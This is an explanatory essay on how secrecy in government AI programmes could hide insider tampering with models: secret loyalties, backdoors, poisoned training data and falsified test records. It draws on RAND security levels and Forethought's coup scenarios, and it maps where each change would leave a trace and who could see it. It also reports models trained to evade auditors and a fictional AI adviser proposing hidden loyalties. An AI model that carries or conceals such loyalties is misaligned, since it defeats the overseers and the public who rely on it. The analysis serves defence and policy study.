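# How secrecy against foreign spies can hide insider tampering with government AI models

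## What does it mean to compartmentalize an AI model, and to tamper with one?

Compartmentalization means dividing people, information and systems into groups that cannot see one another's work. Armies, intelligence services and nuclear weapons programmes use it to limit how much any single spy can learn. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence, and security specialists advise them to go further, because an advanced AI model is a file that a thief can copy. Compartmentalization also limits what honest staff can learn about their colleagues' work, including any secret changes a colleague makes to the model.

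Suppose an engineer with a security clearance tests models for a state AI project. One morning she notices that the model went through another round of training overnight, which nothing in her paperwork mentions. She asks her supervisor why, and he tells her that the reason belongs to a compartment she is not in. This may well be true. Another team may have added material from an intelligence source she isn't cleared to know about, or fixed a weakness the project doesn't want to describe. But she would get the same answer if an official had ordered a change that made the model favour that official, and pressing the point would break the project's rules.

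### The rules that keep her out

Classification sorts information by the harm its release would do. In the United States, officials mark a document Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance is the government's judgement that a person can be trusted with material up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person still sees only what their own task requires, and usually somebody else decides what that is.

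For the most sensitive work, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of members. An official "reads in" a new member, typically by briefing them, having them sign a secrecy agreement and adding their name to the list. A special access program is a US classified program that limits access more tightly than its classification level alone requires. A colleague with a Top Secret clearance who is not on the list may not know what the program does, or that it exists.

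Compartmentalizing an AI project means dividing up access to the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which give it its abilities), the training data, the training code, the test results and the logs of who did what. One team might collect documents without knowing what the model is for. Another might send the model questions through a terminal and never see the data behind the answers, which is roughly the engineer's position. Some of the divisions are physical. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud for US intelligence and defence inside data centres accredited as secure facilities for compartmented information.

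These arrangements mainly serve confidentiality, which means keeping information from outsiders. Information security distinguishes this from integrity, which means preventing anyone from secretly changing the information. A spy who copies the weights breaks confidentiality without changing the model, while an insider who secretly retrains the model breaks integrity even though the weights never leave the building. Some measures help with both. For example, limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people who could steal or tamper with them. But integrity has received much less attention. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note that the research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but that no equivalent maps the threats to integrity or defines levels of protection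 against them.

### How developers make a model, and where someone could change it

Developers start by collecting enormous amounts of data, mostly text and code from the public internet, which they filter with software. Anyone who can publish online can try to plant malicious text in that data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed such text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get round the model's safety rules. They also cite research from the AI company Anthropic, which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights. An insider who writes the filters has much more control than an outsider over whether planted text gets through them.

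In pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts what comes next in the collected text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Someone could tamper with the process by altering the mix of data or the training code. Changing the weights directly is easier to detect, because developers save copies of the model at intervals and log its error at each one. Random noise in the weights causes a sudden rise in error, and deleted weights leave a conspicuous scatter of zeros.

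Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It uses much smaller sets of example answers, along with reinforcement learning, in which people or programs grade the model's answers and training reinforces the behavior that earned good grades. At this stage the developer decides what the model will refuse, whose instructions take priority and how it handles political questions. The engineer's overnight retraining was almost certainly post-training, because pretraining takes far longer.

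Insiders also have the greatest advantage in post-training, because most of the data is private and an attacker usually needs inside access to reach it. Banerjee and Aarne expect that an insider may succeed more often than an outsider, because an insider can study the filters and write data that passes them. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly, because they are more used to worrying about the public internet than about their own staff.

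Testers then measure the model's abilities and look for dangerous behaviour. Someone could drop a test, pass the questions to the people training the model, or edit the record of results. Editing the record leaves the model unchanged but makes the evidence about it false. In deployment, operators load the weights onto servers and add standing instructions and monitoring software, which they can change without retraining the model.

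An attacker can also train a poisoned version of the model separately and substitute it for the approved one at deployment, which is called a model swap. As a defence, Banerjee and Aarne favour a checksum, a short number computed from the weights that changes if the weights do. It works only if somebody outside the attacker's control holds the approved number and compares it with the deployed model's.

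### What counts as tampering

Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to a model, its training data, its training code or its tests. This definition excludes unintended flaws and changes that the developer discloses. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker. If so, it was a defect rather than tampering, although a user would have had trouble telling the difference.

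"Undisclosed" is harder to define. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes records in which the US military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That would be a large change to a commercial model. The public learned of the request only because the news site The Intercept sued for the documents, but the Pentagon and OpenAI both knew about it.

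Nearly everything in a secret programme is hidden from somebody, so the definition of tampering needs to list the people who ought to know about a change. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists operators, auditors and users, and the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds the developer. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized modifications" also covers changes that are authorized but secret. For example, the head of a state programme, with full legal authority over it, might order a change that makes the model favour them. A test of authorization alone would miss this change, but it counts as tampering because it is hidden from the auditors and from the people who rely on the model.

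The kinds of tampering differ mostly in how easy they are to notice. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Ideological bias is a consistent political slant. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because an evaluator can expose it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. They concede, however, that people will disagree about what counts as a neutral answer. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a set trigger is present, so a model can pass its tests and misbehave later. One of their examples is a military drone that works normally until its camera detects a particular visual marker, then fails to engage the target.

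A secret loyalty is an AI model's undisclosed disposition, deliberately instilled, to advance one actor's interests. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state, a company executive or a government official. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes two axes that Kwon and colleagues use to describe these loyalties. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty can be activated, from only when a narrow trigger such as a password appears to whenever the model, which is continually judging, decides the moment is right. Action breadth is the range of things the model might do, from one fixed act to whatever it thinks will best serve the principal.

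A model loyal to a minister could vary in what triggers it and in how it responds. The narrowest version would leave one named file out of its search results whenever a query contained a code word. Another version would also need the code word, but would then choose how to help the minister. A third would need no code word and would monitor all traffic for references to the minister's conduct, responding with the same omission every time. The broadest version would choose both when and how to act. It might soften an intelligence summary one week and steer an investigator towards somebody else the next.

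Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "secret loyalty". In the wider sense, the term covers narrow cases like the code-word model, which is also a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for models that scheme across many situations without a trigger. The models they considered were not yet capable of this, though they thought this might change soon. Secret loyalties in the wider sense already exist in the laboratory. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can train them into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) and that these models have evaded auditors who could only question them. They leave open whether anyone can build the broadest kind with current methods. The wider sense is more useful for government models, since an official who can hide one file with one code word may not need a model that schemes.

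### Which state AI models exist in late 2026

A "state AI model" can be a commercial model adapted for classified networks, a model trained on secret data, or a model that a national project builds for itself. Commercial models are now routine on classified networks in the United States. For a while, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. According to Fortune (2026), it gained access through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which supplied the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the cloud.

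Anthropic then insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes, and after talks collapsed, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It announced agreements with other suppliers on May 1, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which also raises the question of what Congress and the public will hear about the tools' use. The War Department's (the department's current name) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products are to run on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 holds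 information up to Secret and Level 7 is more restricted.

Under secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Military users of Maven, a Palantir system, were already working with ChatGPT and Grok. So the model in a classified system can be replaced within months for reasons unrelated to tampering, and a user who notices a difference has little cause for alarm.

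The nuclear weapons laboratories have similar arrangements. According to the NNSA, the agency that oversees them, OpenAI models run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia also use. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* lists versions of frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and the NNSA among the products of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to science.

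A model trained on a classified report may be able to repeat parts of it later, whereas a model that only reads the report while answering a question keeps nothing of it in its weights. The trained model's weights therefore presumably need the same protection as the report, so fewer people may examine them. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cited a report in MIT Technology Review. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The plan was to try unclassified data first. Public reporting does not establish that the classified training has begun.

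Israel seems to have gone ahead earlier. A March 2025 investigation by three news outlets, published in +972 Magazine as *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, found that the military intelligence unit 8200 was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. According to the Guardian's version, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, a former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the project had already disclosed part of the story in a public talk. This model comes closest to the secret national project in the engineer's story, though its purpose was to analyse intercepts and nobody described it as a rival to the leading commercial systems.

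No government is publicly known to be building a frontier model in secret. In the US government's best-known effort of its own, the Department of Energy (2026) is openly developing Genesis-Science-1 with the company Arcee and intends to release the weights. Nationalization of the leading companies is still a proposal. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if the markets reject them.

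There is no publicly known case of a government planting a secret loyalty in its own model. That is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of misconduct, because a successful secret loyalty leaves little for outsiders to find, and few outsiders can reach the networks these models run on. The concern is based on what researchers have done in experiments and on who would have the opportunity to plant a secret loyalty. Forethought, a research organization, raised it in an April 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Banerjee and Aarne's later report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focuses mostly on foreign states but singles out senior executives among the insiders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from another US think tank, considers the possibility that the model is secretly loyal to someone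 in the executive branch itself.

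## What do defences against theft of a model require?

Security planning for AI has concentrated on theft because US prosecutors have already won a conviction for stealing an AI developer's secrets, while nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a government's own model. A thief might want the model weights or an algorithmic insight, which is a technique or know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to train. Such an insight is often short enough to explain in conversation.

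Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once and adapt it with further training, without paying for the research behind it. A stolen algorithmic insight takes longer to become useful. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for RAND, point out that it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. A rival who stole this method before it was published would have gained no new model to run, but could have used it to make all its own later models more useful.

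About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. At that pace, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as a rival with current methods to get the same result.

### The evidence of spying

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around September 30, 2026. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. Security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, near the room on several dates, though he had no authority to attend meetings there. Federal authorities arrested him on October 9.

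Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left the country, CBS News reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. Alfozan pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting conversations and was out on bond by late November, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. No court has yet decided whether he planted the recorder or, if he did, for whom.

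Authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 in connection with about 2,000 pages of confidential documents on AI and supercomputing infrastructure, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). In August 2026 a judge upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets but dismissed the economic espionage charges, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew of or intended any benefit to the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

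Other reported efforts involved no break-in. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies sent its Claude chatbot more than 16 million queries and used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, although the attacker never gets the weight file. The Korea Daily reports that MI5, the British security service, warned in September 2026 that a research institution linked to China had funded AI and cybersecurity research at British universities and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence.

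None of these cases involved a copied weight file, so the public evidence is stronger for theft of know-how than for theft of weights. But a capable intelligence service might copy weights without leaving a public trace, and governments plan for services that capable.

### Locking up a file

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the scale that most security planners use. It describes five classes of attacker and matches each with a security level meant to stop it.

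| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
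| 5 | Most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also covers insiders, such as senior researchers, who have far less money than a syndicate but already have access. Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, requires only a plausible case that the system would stop most top-priority attacks by the most capable states. No leading developer currently meets it, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force, a non-profit project of AI companies and security specialists, expects that AI will probably automate AI research before developers reach SL5.

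Weights can stay in one place, which makes them much easier to defend. Under the 2024 report, they stay on servers and off laptops even at level 2, so a thief who steals a researcher's computer gets no weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea at the highest level. They wrote it for companies but borrowed heavily from government practice, so it gives a fair idea of what a secret state programme might build.

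The whole development network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. It sits inside windowless, shielded rooms built to an adapted version of the US standard for facilities that hold compartmented information. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the weights and the few systems that must access them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in the enclaves, and researchers may not write and try out code there. Staff need the highest of five vetting levels to enter the rooms unescorted, and two people vetted to that level must be present at all times.

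The draft also sets a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is ten kilobytes a second, copying out the full file would take about three years, yet the enclave could still send well over a thousand words of text every second. A hacker who controlled all the enclave's software could not raise the limit. Each organisation would choose its own limit to suit the size of its model.

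Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, including anything an inspector wanted to take out. They suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and their makers generally don't promise security against physical attacks.

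A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to secure than one that trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that run fixed software and use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Developers could build these facilities now with proven technology, though the restrictions would make them unsuitable for most commercial work.

### Protecting what people know

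The cap on outgoing data that delays the theft of a terabyte for three years would let a 20-kilobyte training recipe out in two seconds. Somebody could also memorise the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable insights, including the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A developer can lock its weights in one room, but it can't confine insights that way because they are spread across code, chat messages, slides, whiteboards and the memories of the many people who need them for their work.

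The 2026 report counts 44 ways to steal an insight. Of these, 38 come from the earlier work on weights and six are new. Four of the new ones are ordinary spying: watching or listening from outside a building, hiding a recorder inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out in friendly conversation. The fifth is former employees taking knowledge with them. In the sixth, an attacker poisons a model's training data to plant a backdoor, so that the model smuggles secrets out when a trigger appears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their list about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room.

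The framework for protecting insights makes compartmentalization its central principle, since nobody can gather every insight into one place. If each group holds only part of the know-how, a spy who recruits one person gets only that part. The framework's insight security levels (ISLs) run from 1 to 5 and match the same five classes of attacker as the scale for weights. Each level includes the protections of all lower levels and the protections for weights at the corresponding level. The framework deals with confidentiality and covers integrity only where the two overlap, so most tampering falls outside it.

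The levels are based on expert judgement. The researchers held a workshop with twenty specialists in May 2025 and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work. The researchers then compared the two sets of scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Most of the group came from security, and only one participant listed expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety. The panel was reasonably qualified to judge how thieves work, but it had little expertise for judging how the restrictions would affect research.

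The experts agreed on the need for compartments, the danger from insiders and spies, and the basic measures at the two lowest levels. They disagreed about physical protection. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, but most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against a state.

They also argued about whether protecting a given secret is worth the disruption to research. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures would be very disruptive. The highest security levels would be cheaper for a government that already has shielded buildings and a clearance system than for a company, so a state programme is the most likely to implement them in full.

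### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company, FrontierOrg. One team has developed a training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

With almost no security, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. ISL1 adds encrypted messages, better login checks and software that looks for intruders. But any employee who can log in can still open the recipe, so a spy needs only one employee's password.

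ISL2 introduces need-to-know as an informal habit. If Dr. Chen has a question about another team's work, she asks her manager, who asks that team's leader, who sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. This depends on managers' discipline, but a hacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account now finds only her own team's material and whatever others have sent her. ISL2 also adds exit procedures and whistleblower protection.

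At ISL3 the company formalizes this habit. Each compartment has a list of members, a separate secrecy agreement and a codeword that doesn't hint at its contents. The recipe is in the ALPINE compartment, and Dr. Chen is a member of SUMMIT. After ALPINE's owner gives permission, one of its members writes her a sanitized summary. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. An employee who tried to collect secrets from many compartments would set off a series of such alerts. The company also bans personal devices and USB drives for this work, and it monitors staff for unusual behaviour. The paper compares these conditions to those at security-conscious defence contractors.

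ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE must now approve Dr. Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique marker so investigators can trace a leak to her, and the operating system restricts where she can send anything she writes based on it. Staff need approval for foreign travel, must disclose relationships that might expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas. They must also take holidays while others do their jobs, because a stand-in may notice misuse that the usual person has been hiding.

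At ISL5 the company separates the buildings and the people as well. ALPINE and SUMMIT work in isolated, shielded facilities with no network between them, and they buy equipment through different suppliers. Staff in the most sensitive compartments belong to only one compartment or a closely related set, and must observe a cooling-off period before transferring. They can't work remotely and may have to live on site.

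Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE, so she sends her question to administrators whose clearance doesn't cover its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point. Staff wipe the drive afterwards.

These compartments make theft much harder for a foreign intelligence service. If it breaks into SUMMIT, it learns nothing about ALPINE beyond the summaries ALPINE has sent, and a recruit in one compartment can't reach another. The service therefore needs a separate operation for each compartment. Dr. Chen gets her answer, but she has to take it on trust because she can't compare it with the recipe.

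The two highest levels take years to prepare because shielded buildings need specialised construction and accreditation, and vetting enough staff is slow. The authors expect some of the measures to need government support. They take no position on which insights deserve this much protection.

### When the model itself holds the secrets

These rules work for secrets in documents and in people's heads, but a model trained on the documents may repeat parts of them to anyone allowed to question it. One person who spoke to Fortune called this a Catch-22, because a model with too little information can't do its job and a model with enough "knows too much".

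Coding assistants already cause a smaller version of the problem. An assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest lines from a project that its user has no right to open. In 2025 researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract code and access keys from private projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from ISL2 upwards, developers review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. At ISL4 they also rule out assistants that run on another company's servers.

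For classified material, the cautious rule is to give full access to a model only to people cleared to see all of its training data. Suppose an agency trains a model on reports from three compartments with 200 members each, and only 12 people belong to all three. Under this rule, only those 12 may question the model freely or test it.

The agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but then no model could connect facts from different compartments, which may have been the reason for building one. It could also keep the secrets out of the training data and have the model look up documents when it answers. That protects the compartments only if the model searches only the documents its user is cleared to read, in which case the user couldn't get those connections either.

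ISL5 makes the problem even harder because staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to two unrelated ones at once. If an agency trained a model on data from both, nobody would have the clearance to use or check it.

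## How can those defences hide a change made from inside?

Dr. Chen had to trust ALPINE's summary because she couldn't compare it with the recipe. That was a minor drawback when the danger was theft, but if the head of ALPINE had tampered with the model, the same restriction could hide the change from her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote her story to show how compartments frustrate a thief, so the point about tampering is an inference from their rules, not one of their findings.

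### What each person would see

Suppose FrontierOrg now builds models for a government. ALPINE's head wants the next model to play down complaints about a minister whenever a question contains a certain phrase. He writes a few hundred example answers that do this, then adds a line to the training code that loads them alongside the data from Dr. Chen's team.

In the version of the company with almost no security, Dr. Chen downloads the whole recipe, including its settings and the analysis behind them. She knows what data her team supplied, so a line that loads another file would stand out to her more than to almost anyone. She might still miss it, but dozens of other people can read the same channel. At ISL1 she can still open ALPINE's files. From ISL2 upwards she gets a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data, and at ISL5 she doesn't know whom to ask. The summary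 can be completely accurate and still leave out the extra line, because that line has no bearing on her question.

The same thing happens at every stage of the work.

| Stage | Trace of the change | Who could see it in an open company | Who could see it at ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An extra file of example answers | Any researcher who looks through the data | ALPINE; Dr. Chen's team sees only what it supplied |
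| Training code | A line that loads the file | Anyone who can open the code | ALPINE and whoever approves its code |
| Weights | Slightly different numbers | Researchers who experiment on the model | A few custodians, who have nothing to compare them with |
| Test results | An odd answer when the phrase appears | Testers and everyone who uses the model at work | Testers, who have no reason to try the phrase |
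| Deployment | None, because the altered weights are the approved ones | Operators, who find that the checksum matches | Operators, who find that the checksum matches |

Nobody at ISL5 outside ALPINE sees anything unusual. Dr. Chen's list of data is complete, the tester's model passes, and the operator's checksum matches because the change came before anyone approved the weights. Comparing Dr. Chen's list with ALPINE's code would reveal the problem, but the compartments exist to stop people from doing that.

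An open company could miss the change too, because few people read training code unless their work requires it, even when they have access. But a tamperer there has to worry about every colleague who might look, while ALPINE's head has to worry only about the people in ALPINE.

### Who joins, and what everyone else hears

He also has some say over who is in ALPINE. A compartment's owner decides what leaves it, and if the tamperer decides who enters, he can leave out the colleague most likely to object without explaining why. He could also put the extra file in a small compartment with its own codeword, so that most of ALPINE's members know only that the training code loads something they aren't cleared to read.

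People at the very top can instead exempt themselves from secrecy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) predicts that developers will restrict access to their most powerful models, even for staff, but that the restrictions may not bind chief executives. An executive could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive or reduces the company's legal risk, and a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse either.

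Colleagues who do get suspicious may learn nothing by asking, like the engineer whose supervisor told her that the overnight retraining belonged to another compartment. If one unexplained change in a thousand is improper, she should still put the chance at one in a thousand after hearing this, because honest and dishonest supervisors would both say she has no need to know. In an open company, a supervisor with something to hide would have to invent a reason, and she could check it.

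If she keeps asking, she starts to look like a spy. An honest employee who asked several compartments about the change would set off the same ISL3 alerts as a thief. At ISL4, a security team gets alerts about unusual meetings and can draw on the content of staff messages. From ISL2 upwards, the framework gives her a protected channel for reporting misconduct, but she needs something to report. So far she knows only that a round of training took place and that someone politely refused to answer her questions.

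Another ISL4 measure could spoil one of her best clues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps", in which security staff give people slightly different versions of a training recipe, a setting or an internal document. If a version turns up outside, the differences identify who leaked it. But if two employees compare notes and find that their settings differ, they now have an innocent explanation, and anyone who had altered a setting for other reasons could offer the same one.

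### When machines do the work

Tampering takes labour, and every person who helps is a possible witness. In April 2025 Forethought judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, partly because it took so much technical work. Forethought expected automated AI research to remove this obstacle. A leader with sole control of capable research systems could have them write the data, run the training and prepare the tests. Once one generation of models had the loyalty, the leader could tell those models to build it into the next.

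This matters particularly for the most secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory close to fully automated AI research as a primary use for their SL5 standard, and they cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The draft standard allows AI models to write and run experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, using code that hasn't been through full human review. Code still needs testing and a signature before it can run inside an enclave. That check would remain after people had stopped writing the code, but the person responsible for it might be the only one left who could be asked about the code.

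The research systems could help prevent and report tampering. Forethought recommends training them to refuse to help plant secret loyalties, logging requests made to them, and having them alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. But honest researchers make similar requests, because auditors need models with hidden loyalties to practise on. Forethought suggests allowing such work but checking the logs against each person's official duties, or requiring several people to approve it. Both safeguards rely on people, so they depend on who chooses those people.

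### How much do numbers matter?

As a toy calculation, suppose k people know enough about a model's training to recognise tampering if they came across it, and each has a 1% chance of noticing. The chance that all of them miss it is (0.99)^k, so the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (0.99)^k. If each also has a 0.1% chance of leaking the programme's secrets, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (0.999)^k.

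| Informed people (k) | Chance that someone notices tampering | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Cutting the group from 200 people to five almost eliminates leaks, but it also means that a tamperer who would probably have been caught almost certainly won't be. The 1% and 0.1% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI programme.

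Even with these figures, whether the larger group is better depends on how likely tampering is, because people can notice it only if it happens. If the chance of tampering is 1%, informing 200 people rather than five lowers the chance of undetected tampering by about 0.8 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by almost 18 points. The larger group would then be worthwhile only if undetected tampering did at least 22 times as much harm as a leak. If the chance of tampering were 10%, undetected tampering would need to be only about twice as harmful as a leak. So much of the disagreement between people who fear spies and people who fear their own leaders probably comes from how likely they think each threat is.

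The formula holds only if people notice things independently. Suppose the 200 work in ten teams of 20, and everyone in a team relies on the same summary. There are then only ten independent chances of noticing, and the probability that someone notices falls from 87% to just under 10%. If all 200 rely on a single log and the tamperer has falsified it, they have one chance between them, and informing more people doesn't help.

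This calculation also assumes that people who notice will speak up. If only one in ten would, the chance of a report drops from 87% to 18% for the group of 200, and the chance for the group of five drops to 0.5%. The report also has to reach somebody other than the tamperer. Strict secrecy probably makes people less willing to report, since they can't easily tell whether what they saw was wrong and may break the rules by describing it.

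Each person's 1% chance of noticing a change depends on what they can see. Compartments could leave all 200 people in their jobs but narrow each one's view until that chance was 0.05%, and the group's chance would be about 10%. Five people with full access, enough time and the right training might each have a one-in-three chance. Together they would reach 87%, the same as the original 200, with only a 0.5% chance of a leak. This is the most hopeful result in the model, because a secret programme could guard against both spies and tamperers by giving a few good reviewers full access, as long as the tamperer doesn't choose them.

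The leak figures may understate the risk for a small group. A foreign intelligence service that wants a secret held by five people will concentrate on those five, so each may be more likely to leak than a member of a large group. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, the group's total would be 5%, the same as for 50 people under the original assumption.

### One project and no rivals

People outside a programme can also notice tampering. Rival developers are the best placed to do so, since they have the expertise and a reason to embarrass a competitor. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It argues that a single project could probably plant secret loyalties undetected more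 easily, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

According to the 2025 report on coups, a project with no close rival would understand how to create and detect secret loyalties far better than anyone else, so no outsider could check its models properly. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems it used might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. Several projects of similar ability could have their models monitor one another in sensitive work, but a project far ahead of the rest doesn't have that option. If the government and the armed forces depended on the same supplier, they would all inherit any hidden loyalty in its models.

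Forethought illustrates this with a fictional Project Prometheus, which the US government sets up in 2030 to develop superintelligence under one authority. Its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The new models pass rigorous security testing because no other organisation is advanced enough to find what he has done. A fictional story can't show that real testers would fail, and Forethought notes that detection methods will improve along with concealment methods.

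Forethought also concedes that centralisation may improve security. A single project has fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. The 2024 note concludes that, other things being equal, it would be harder to steal from. But it would be a more tempting target and might attract stronger attacks earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to defend than several smaller projects combined. Governments could also give strong protection to several companies without merging them.

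The 2024 note, which describes itself as rough, concludes that nobody should feel confident about whether centralisation would do more good or more harm. Its best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm, because it concentrates power.

This argument concerns the number of capable projects, not how compartmentalized each one is. A government could run three rival projects and heavily compartmentalize all of them. But a rival can only expose what it can examine, and engineers at a competing company can't question a model on a classified network the way they can a public chatbot. Secrecy therefore removes some of the protection that rivals offer, even when there are plenty of them. A government with several suppliers could recover part of that protection by having one company's model check another's work inside the classified network.

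### The case that compartments protect the model

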